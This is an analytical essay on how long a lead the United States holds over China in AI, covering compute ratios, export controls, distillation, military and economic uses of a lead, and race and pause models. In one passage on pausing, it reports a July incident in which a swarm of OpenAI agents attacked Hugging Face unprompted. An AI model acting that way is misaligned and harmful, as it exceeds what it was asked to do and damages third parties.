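*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), a LessWrong essay, argues that a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough for world domination during much of human history, but was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings changes 10 to 100 times as fast as that revolution did, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

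The calculation is simple division, and the lower end of the result is close to the lags that analysts now measure between the United States and China. But the 30-year figure is a judgment about history, and the essay's writer accepted in the discussion that the advantage might depend on how many more ideas the leader has, not on its lead in time. If so, the advantage depends on the capability gap, and the required lead shrinks only because the leader gains more each month.

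Christiano disagreed with Bostrom in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else together. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

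This objection is strong against a single company gaining a decisive advantage, but weaker when the leader is a large country. A country with a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its productivity to match all the others combined. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano himself agreeing that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated.

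*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, but argues that such a lead may be hard to establish. For the lags measured in 2026, the argument depends on whether the steepest part of AI's growth will last less than a year. If it lasts several years and growth stays exponential, a lead of four to eight months leaves the follower at most a few doublings behind.

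### What a fixed lag requires

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway slip road, with the follower three seconds behind. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. The essay corrects an earlier argument by the same writer, who had confused the growing distance with a growing lead in time. The comparison works only if the cars accelerate in the same way and independently of each other. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as when both countries use the same published research, the lead in seconds shrinks even while the distance grows a little.

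Rates of improvement fit the assumption for some pairs of developers but not for others. By scaling01's estimates, OpenAI gained 14.3 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so the gap would widen by half a point a year. Anthropic gained 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included. If that pace continued, its gap over Moonshot would widen by about 11 points a year, and the forward-looking lag would grow by more than nine months each year.

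A lag can also shrink while the capability gap stays constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause development when the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after a year, and 5.7 months if it did so after two years.

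The capability gap is the same on all three dates, but the backward-looking lag grows from six months to 30 because, by the last date, 30 months have passed since the leader was at the follower's level. Gan's figures come from a hypothetical scenario in which computing power doubles every six months, and are not estimates for the United States and China. But they show that during a pause, the usual measure of China's lag could rise while the time China needed to catch up fell.

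## What sets the length of the lag

If China trails because copying takes time, the lag should stay the same length. Suppose Chinese developers need seven months to match an American model, including the time to learn from its outputs, published research, open weights, and people who change jobs, and then to train their own. They would stay seven months behind whether AI was improving quickly or slowly. If they trail because they have fewer chips, the lag depends on how fast compute and algorithms are improving.

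### From a compute shortage to a lag

Suppose the follower has *R* times less effective compute than the leader, and effective compute grows *G*-fold a year in both countries. The follower now has what the leader had *L* years ago. Since then the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of G^L, so:

G^L = R

L = ln R / ln G

With a sevenfold shortage and growth of about 15-fold a year, the lag is 1.95 / 2.71 = 0.72 years, or about nine months. With the same shortage and the roughly 4.5-fold growth that flat budgets might still allow, the lag would be 1.95 / 1.50 = 1.29 years, or about 16 months.

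Slower growth lengthens the lag but does not change the capability gap, because the leader still has seven times the effective compute. Each 15-fold rise in effective compute corresponds to about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a sevenfold advantage corresponds to about 10 points at either growth rate.

| Cause of the lag | Growth per year | Lag | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
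|---|---|---|---|
| Copying takes seven months | 4.5-fold | 7 months | 2.4 times |
| Copying takes seven months | 15-fold | 7 months | 4.9 times |
| Sevenfold compute shortage | 4.5-fold | 16 months | 7 times |
| Sevenfold compute shortage | 15-fold | 9 months | 7 times |

A one-month lead gives the leader 13 per cent more effective compute at the slower growth rate and 25 per cent more at the faster one. Faster growth therefore increases the advantage from each month of a lead, but it increases the total advantage only if the lag is fixed in calendar time. If the lag comes from a compute shortage, faster growth also shortens the lead, and the two effects cancel out. Faster growth can even make such a lead less useful, because the leader has each new capability to itself for nine months instead of 16.

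The formula also shows how hard it is to lengthen a lead by cutting off chips. At 15-fold annual growth, doubling the shortage from sevenfold to 14-fold adds only three months. A 12-month lead requires a 15-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold one. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the same leads require advantages of 4.5-fold and about 20-fold, respectively.

In reality the two countries' growth rates differ. If compute grows fivefold a year in both countries but algorithms improve threefold in the leading country and twofold in the other, effective compute grows 15-fold and 10-fold. A sevenfold advantage becomes 10.5-fold after a year, and the lag grows by almost two months.

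### How large the shortage is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, roughly seven times the 10 per cent or so that has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though this count left out smuggled chips.

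The ratio is much larger for chips being made now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

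Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar figure in the Council's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He projected Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, on production assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. Anthropic quotes the same two percentages.

A comparison of two companies differs from a comparison of their countries because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also treats everything Nvidia makes as American. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates an American advantage of 21 to 49 times for all AI chips made in 2026, if China gets no foreign chips.

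These ratios for new chips matter because the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, chips sold in the past year make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. If China had to rely on its own factories, its sevenfold shortage would soon grow towards 25-fold.

| US advantage | What it measures | Lag at 15-fold growth | Lag at 4.5-fold growth |
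|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | Chips that reached each country since 2022 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 11 times | Forecast if the US tightens its restrictions | 11 months | 19 months |
| 25 times | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 14 months | 26 months |
| 100 times | The same in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese memory | 20 months | 37 months |

The elevenfold figure, from a study that Anthropic cites, is just short of the 15-fold advantage that a 12-month lead would require at the recent growth rate. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead therefore requires slower growth, a much larger shortage than the study forecasts, or an end to copying as well.

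The formula also treats a country's chips as if they all went into one training run, but Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Export controls therefore do more damage to a country's whole AI industry than to any single model. If a Chinese developer put a larger share of its chips into its best model than its American rivals did, the lag would be shorter than the one calculated from the national ratio.

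The shortage could also be worse for individual developers than for the country. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI. It would be better to use each developer's compute in the formula. Epoch AI has begun to estimate that figure for five of the largest developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

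### What Chinese developers say about chips

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) reported similar caution across the industry.

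These companies want to buy Nvidia's chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. DeepSeek's experience with Chinese chips is better evidence. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and the company still generated most of its output to users on Western hardware. DeepSeek's researchers had found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100.

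There are also signs of improvement. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as something that still needs to be checked.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade figures show signs of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

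If China lost this third, the American advantage would rise from sevenfold to about 10.5-fold. At 15-fold annual growth, the lag would lengthen by less than two months. Smuggling may have a larger effect on particular companies. According to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a US official said that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's best chip, the Blackwell, which American law bars from China.

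Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, unless they are on a sanctions list or use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. The lower figure would reduce a sevenfold American advantage to about fivefold, and the lag from nine months to seven. The upper figure would mean that Chinese companies used more than half of the world's AI compute, which hardly fits their complaints about a shortage.

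In July, the White House made both kinds of accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". That leaves open whether K3 itself was trained on them. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reported that he gave no details of how the government knew about the distillation, and that Moonshot had not replied to a request for comment.

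Legal sales would shorten the lag more than smuggling does. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would cut the American advantage in chips made in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. At 15-fold growth, that corresponds to a lag of between less than one month and eight months. The Institute for Progress (2026) later estimated that even the limited sales possible under the January export rule could bring China about four times the computing power it could make for itself that year. But the large H200 sales that were expected did not happen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports.

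AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes setting exports so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times China's compute, slightly below the paper's estimate of the current ratio. By the formula, that would preserve a lag of nine or ten months at 15-fold growth, and a shorter lag if growth speeds up.

### What copying can explain

Americans allege distillation on a very large scale. Anthropic says Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style.

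The resemblance is some evidence for the accusation, though a model could also pick up some of Claude's habits from text posted online. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, but Google and OpenAI report similar campaigns, and developers short of compute are unlikely to ignore such a cheap source of training data.

It is harder to establish how much distillation helps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. Chan (2026) pointed to published Chinese work that American researchers recognise as original, such as DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation. McGuire, who favours much tougher controls than Chan, agrees that distillation replaces only part of the training process.

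K3's release date and score suggest that copying Fable 5's answers was not enough to match it. K3 came out only weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training. If copying answers were enough, K3 could have been about as good as Fable and only weeks behind. Instead, it scored about seven ECI points lower, and analysts put it roughly five months behind the frontier. Working out how Anthropic built Fable may take longer than collecting its answers, and Moonshot would still need the chips to use what it learned.

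Copying and a compute shortage can therefore work together. If copying cuts the compute needed to reach a known level of capability by a factor *c*, the formula becomes:

L = ln(R/c) / ln G

With a sevenfold shortage and 15-fold growth, a six-month lag would mean a *c* of about 1.8, so copying would only have to save Chinese developers a little under half the compute they would otherwise need. Both causes could therefore contribute to the lag without either being very strong. The calculation doesn't prove that copying saved this much, because an error in *R* or *G* would change the answer.

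Other kinds of copying are legal and go in both directions. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's. American companies can adopt them too, so an efficiency gain that a Chinese company publishes doesn't reduce the American lead for long. According to Chan, American companies have become less willing to publish their best research. This should lengthen the time it takes to copy them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defends distillation for making smaller models and condemns only covert copying.

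### Keeping the strongest models private

A company that can't stop rivals from distilling its models can lengthen the lag by delaying their access. If copying takes four months from the day outsiders can use a model, and the developer first keeps the model private for three months, the lag becomes seven months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The Trump administration has since restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

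K3 may be weak in cybersecurity because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, which leaves anyone who distils Claude with few examples to learn from. K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned from Claude's answers on every subject except those where the safeguards blocked them.

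This is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. If blocked answers were the main obstacle, we would also expect Chinese models to trail by longer in cybersecurity than overall, but CAISI found the opposite for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

A company that withholds a model loses revenue that would help pay for chips. Withholding also works poorly if only one company does it, because a Chinese developer can distil whichever strong model is still on sale. The benefit could grow, however, as AI does more AI research. Anthropic says that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research. Companies that kept the strongest models to themselves would have better research tools than anyone else and might improve faster.

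### The case for a widening lead

Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which make every chip more useful. The company argues that this loop will tighten as AI takes over more of the research. Feith (2026) likewise told the US Senate that compute was likely the "decisive factor".

This compounding may be slow. Even if algorithms improved threefold a year in the United States and only twofold in China, which would be a very large difference, the lag would take about a decade to reach 24 months. It would grow faster only if China's supply of chips also grew more slowly than the American supply, or if AI research tools greatly favoured their owners.

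China's supply of AI chips may well grow more slowly, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own memory supply in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 per cent. By then the processors themselves are becoming the limit, because export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits.

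So far, China's lag hasn't grown as its chip shortage has worsened. In December 2025 McGuire forecast that China's compute shortage would get worse. By July 2026 he was saying that China was "not falling further behind" and remained six to eight months behind, though it relied increasingly on American technology. One would expect this if smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation were making up for the shortage.

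Faster growth could have had the same effect. A fivefold shortage with 10-fold growth produces a lag of 8.4 months, and a sevenfold shortage with 15-fold growth produces one of 8.6 months, so the American advantage could have risen by 40 per cent with almost no change in the lag. In cybersecurity, where progress has been especially fast, the lag seems to have shrunk. The British government's AI Security Institute put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind later, according to The Decoder. A compute shortage combined with faster growth would produce this pattern, but so would better copying.

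### The case for a follower that keeps up

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a follower can eventually match any existing model even if it never gets more chips. The follower can also see which of the leader's approaches worked, so it avoids repeating some failed experiments. These advantages help a follower stay close but do not by themselves put it ahead, because there is nothing to copy at the frontier.

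Overtaking would require more chips, and Chan thinks export controls will help China make them. He argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed the government and industry to build a supply chain that the United States can't cut off. Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools are advancing too. According to the journal American Affairs, every new Chinese chip factory could get half its tools from domestic suppliers by 2028.

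Chinese chipmakers can gain share in their home market without China catching up in compute. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 per cent in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, but the world's new AI computing capacity is growing much faster than that. The gap between the best Chinese and Western chips has also stopped shrinking. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best Chinese chips had gone from a tenth of the computing power of Western ones in 2018 to a third. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei's current chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's on paper, and expects Nvidia's to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027.

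China has most of the other things it would need. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and has been building power stations much faster than the United States for years. Plentiful electricity makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. TIME concludes that electricity could become critical if China's supply of chips increased.

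AI researchers can move between countries. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at the leading AI conference NeurIPS in 2022. Dan Wang writes in his Hoover Institution essay that many of them move to the United States for higher pay and more compute. A chip shortage can therefore also lead some researchers to leave China.

Money would still be a problem for Chinese companies if the controls ended. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. According to McGuire, American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. Some of the gap in investment may be because Chinese companies can't buy the chips they want, so they would probably spend more if they could.

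Over the past year, Wang has stopped thinking that China is better placed in the long run. He had expected it to have nearly every other advantage once it solved its compute problem. But the compute gap keeps widening, Beijing itself restricts purchases of Nvidia's chips, and he thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Chan's forecast could still prove right in the 2030s, but Anthropic's forecast is about a lead in 2028, when Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips still to be three or four years behind Nvidia's.

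## What a country can do with a lead of months or years

Before a country gains anything from having a model first, somebody has to turn it into a safer network, a better weapon or a more productive factory. This takes about a month for some uses and decades for others. Suppose the leader gets a model *L* months before the follower, and the two countries need *C1* and *C2* months to put it to a particular use. The leader then has that use to itself for:

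exclusive period = L + C2 − C1

If both countries work equally fast, the leader finishes *L* before the follower, however long the work takes. If *L* is longer than *C1*, the leader finishes before the follower has the model, so the follower can't use the model to respond. But if *C1* is many times longer than *L*, a small difference in how fast they work can cancel the whole lead.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

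A short lead is easiest to use in cybersecurity. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Scaling01 doesn't expect a Chinese model of the same ability until March 2027. At their 2025 pace, April's fixes would have taken them almost 20 months, longer than the roughly 11 months between April and the forecast date.

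The figure comes from the company that sells the model, and a count of bugs doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. Firefox is also a favourable case because it updates itself on most users' computers. A hospital or a power station may run old software for years, since an update could stop its machines from working. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

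Attackers need less time than defenders, because one open flaw may be enough. The leading country could use its head start to break into a rival's networks and remain there after the rival closes the flaw. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to an automatic Gatling gun and said China was "still sharpening" its swords.

If models keep improving, each one will find flaws that the last one missed, and the leader will get a new head start with every release. If they plateaued, the follower would reach the same level, and defenders would gradually repair most of the flaws that any model could find. The leader would keep only what it had gained while it was ahead.

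### Weapons and armies

Anthropic claims that a government can field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", including autonomous targeting and coordinating drone swarms as well as hacking. Military purchasing is usually much slower. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version.

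Project Maven is a fairer comparison, because it added software to drones that the United States already flew. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and had the software in use about eight months later. Much of the work, such as arranging contracts and secure computers, happens only once. After that, replacing the model with a better one could well take weeks, as Anthropic says. A lead in models is therefore worth most to an army that has already learned to use older ones.

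China's army may be doing this. Anthropic reports that the army buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Those models trailed the frontier by months, which suggests that early military uses don't need the best model available. Intelligence work may benefit sooner, because an agency that already has intercepted messages could run a new model on them the day it arrived. In ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei named intelligence analysis as one way AI would add to national power.

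### Economic growth

Economies adopt AI more slowly than models improve. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in early August 2025. That is a 2.6-fold rise in about two years, while the best model's time horizon rose about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

A lag also does little economic harm when the benefit comes gradually. Suppose AI adds two percentage points a year to growth in both countries, but the follower gets each model seven months later. Its economy will be about 1.2 per cent smaller than it would be without the lag (2 × 7/12). If the leader's firms were slow to adopt AI and gained only one point a year, the follower would catch up in about 14 months and then move ahead.

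The table applies the formula to all three purposes, on the assumption that the follower puts AI to use 10 per cent faster than the leader. A minus sign means that the follower gets there first. Forty years is roughly how long American factories took to get most of the benefit from electricity.

| Use | Time the leader needs | Exclusive period, 7-month lead | Exclusive period, 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
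| Repairing a browser | 1 month | 7 months | 24 months |
| Adding software to existing drones | 8 months | 6 months | 23 months |
| Building a new major weapon | 12 years | −7 months | 10 months |
| Spreading AI through the economy | 40 years | −41 months | −24 months |

The 10 per cent is only an example, and the leader could just as well be the faster of the two. But in the bottom two rows, a modest difference in speed matters more than a seven-month lead.

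### Whether a lead can be decisive

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to automate AI research, make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and then speed up research in other fields, including weapons. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition's military technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead.

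A rough calculation shows how much faster research would have to become. Suppose AI makes the leader's weapons research *m* times as fast, while the follower works at the old speed until it gets the same AI *L* years later. By then the leader has gained (m − 1) × L years of ordinary research. For this to equal 20 years:

m = 1 + 20 / L

| Lead in AI | How many times faster weapons research must become |
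|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 |
| 12 months | 21 |
| 24 months | 11 |

METR's findings imply that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as fast, and AI research is an unusually easy field to speed up. Weapons research also requires prototypes and test flights, and a finished design still has to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner is writing about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so today's figures can't disprove his argument, but they do show that a seven-month lead would be decisive only after an enormous and abrupt acceleration. If the acceleration is gradual, the follower's research speeds up too, seven months later, and the leader gains only the difference between the two speeds. His argument also requires AI to become able to automate research before its capability levels off.

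The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for turning a lead into dominance. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had built only about 50 bombs by then. The precedent applies less to hacking than to drones and missiles, which have to be manufactured, because software can be copied much faster than a bomb can be built.

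Anthropic claims less than Aschenbrenner. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the American lead has reached 12 to 24 months and is still growing, partly for political reasons. Better models attract allies and customers, a larger alliance sets the rules for AI, talented researchers move to where the most advanced work is done, and the United States gains bargaining power over Beijing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them faster in its economy, army and police. Huawei and Alibaba run cheaper, slightly weaker models in data centres across poorer countries, and democracies have no security advantage even though they developed the technology first.

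These scenarios change several things at once, so they don't isolate the value of the lead. In the first, America is ahead in models, adoption and exports, while in the second, China is close in models and ahead in adoption. Neither shows what would happen if the United States had a two-year lead but its firms were slow to use it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei, asking how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination and why manufacturing, energy and logistics should count for so little.

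The cycle in the first scenario also depends on continued growth. If models levelled off, cheap Chinese ones would soon be almost as good, and foreign customers would have little reason to pay more. With exponential growth and a fixed lag, customers with the hardest tasks would always need the leader's models, but cheaper models would be good enough for a growing number of tasks.

### Adoption over invention

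Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen by spreading important technologies widely rather than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy by spreading machine tools and related methods across its industries, which it could do because it trained so many ordinary mechanical engineers.

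Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why AI might follow the same pattern. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage can only go so fast, and progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Faster progress in models speeds up only the beginning of this process.

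China's government seems to agree. In RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Kyle Chan and colleagues describe an industrial policy that supports everything from chips to applications, mainly to promote economic growth. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts models one or two years behind for about a decade while it catches up in chips, and meanwhile puts AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than America does.

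A target for how many devices have AI in them isn't evidence that people use it well. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory doesn't imply that China will lead in adoption. Astral Codex Ten adds that the strategy makes sense only if superintelligence is far off, since a government that expected it soon probably wouldn't accept reaching it two years late.

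A plateau would suit this position best, because both countries would end up with equally good models and differ only in adoption. If growth continues, a more capable model might do some of the adoption work itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Regulators and customers would still have to trust the result. Even so, adoption will probably take less than the 40 years that electricity needed, since factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while AI software runs on computers firms already own.

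### Rivals who attack before the lead is decisive

Both of these positions assume that the follower stands by while the leader pulls ahead, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival that was close to dominating it through AI. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The threatened state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort it could bomb data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the situation of the great powers. If the paper is right, a country can't expect to keep a decisive lead, because getting close to one would provoke an attack.

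Deterrence of this kind works only if a government can tell when its rival is nearing a decisive lead. The 1963 test-ban treaty could prohibit atmospheric nuclear tests because they are visible from far away, but it left out underground tests, which are not. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws this comparison to show how hard it would be to verify a speed limit on AI, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. The same difficulty weakens deterrence, because a government that can't tell how close its rival is might attack too late, or attack a rival that was nowhere near a decisive lead.

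The leader's models would also help it defend its data centres against hackers. They wouldn't stop missiles, but a government that fired missiles at data centres in a nuclear-armed country would risk its own destruction. Its threat to do so would be believable only if leaving the data centres alone looked nearly as bad.

Whether a lagging country has a reason to attack the leader depends on how AI capability grows. If capability plateaus, nobody would have a reason to attack. If it grows at a steady exponential rate and the lag stays fixed, the leader's relative advantage never changes, so no particular month would look like the last chance to act. Faster-than-exponential growth gives the follower the strongest motive to attack and the least time to do so. Anthropic predicts the opposite effect in its favourable scenario, where an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression.

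### What a pause costs

A country can also use part of its lead to develop AI more cautiously. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei said in the 2025 interview that he wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead through export controls and use some of that time to make AI safer. If the two countries were level, he said, neither could risk slowing down.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down with a much shorter lead. He was worried by the pace of progress and by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to align their models, that is, to make them behave as intended.

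A pause of *P* months shortens a country's lead by at most *P* months. Suppose the American frontier is two years from the critical level, and developers slow down so that reaching it takes three. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, it will get there in 31 months, five months before the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists on a slowdown that doesn't let China overtake, which is why he combines it with chip controls and measures against distillation.

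But China might not keep its pace if it had fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers halve it through distillation (training their models on the outputs of American ones).

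If copying helps a follower only up to the level the leader has already reached, it would let China match the paused American models after seven months. China couldn't surpass them until its own compute was enough to reach that level without copying, which would take 13 months from the start of the pause.

| Length of the American pause | Lead afterwards if China doesn't rely on copying | Lead afterwards if it does |
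|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | none | none |
| 12 months | China leads by 5 months | none |
| 18 months | China leads by 11 months | China leads by 5 months |

Copying therefore makes a long pause less dangerous, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a short one. The last column is probably too favourable to the United States, because the data and methods Chinese developers had copied would still be useful to them after they drew level.

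ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or on automated research would shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, halving the leader's compute would shorten its lead by only about three months. Keeping finished models private for another six months might not shorten the lead, since it would delay copying by the same amount, and the revenue that American labs lost wouldn't necessarily go to their Chinese competitors.

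### Two models of a race

A longer lead gives a country more room to be cautious, but it still has to choose caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. Each team gives up an amount of capability, *s*, between 0 and 1, to make its AI safer. The team with the most capability left builds the AI, and its *s* is also the chance that it avoids a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

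Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as the second number is at least as large as the first, so the most safety the leader can afford is:

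s = Δ / e

Once Δ reaches *e*, the leader can choose complete safety and still finish first. If complete safety takes 12 months of extra work and the lead is seven months, Δ is 7/12, or 0.58. At maximum enmity, the chance of avoiding disaster is 58 per cent. A 12-month lead would be enough at any level of enmity, which supports Amodei's wish for a longer one. A seven-month lead would also be enough if *e* fell to 0.58. Measures that lengthen the lead can also make the rival more hostile, and if Δ and *e* both rise by half, the leader has no more room for safety than before.

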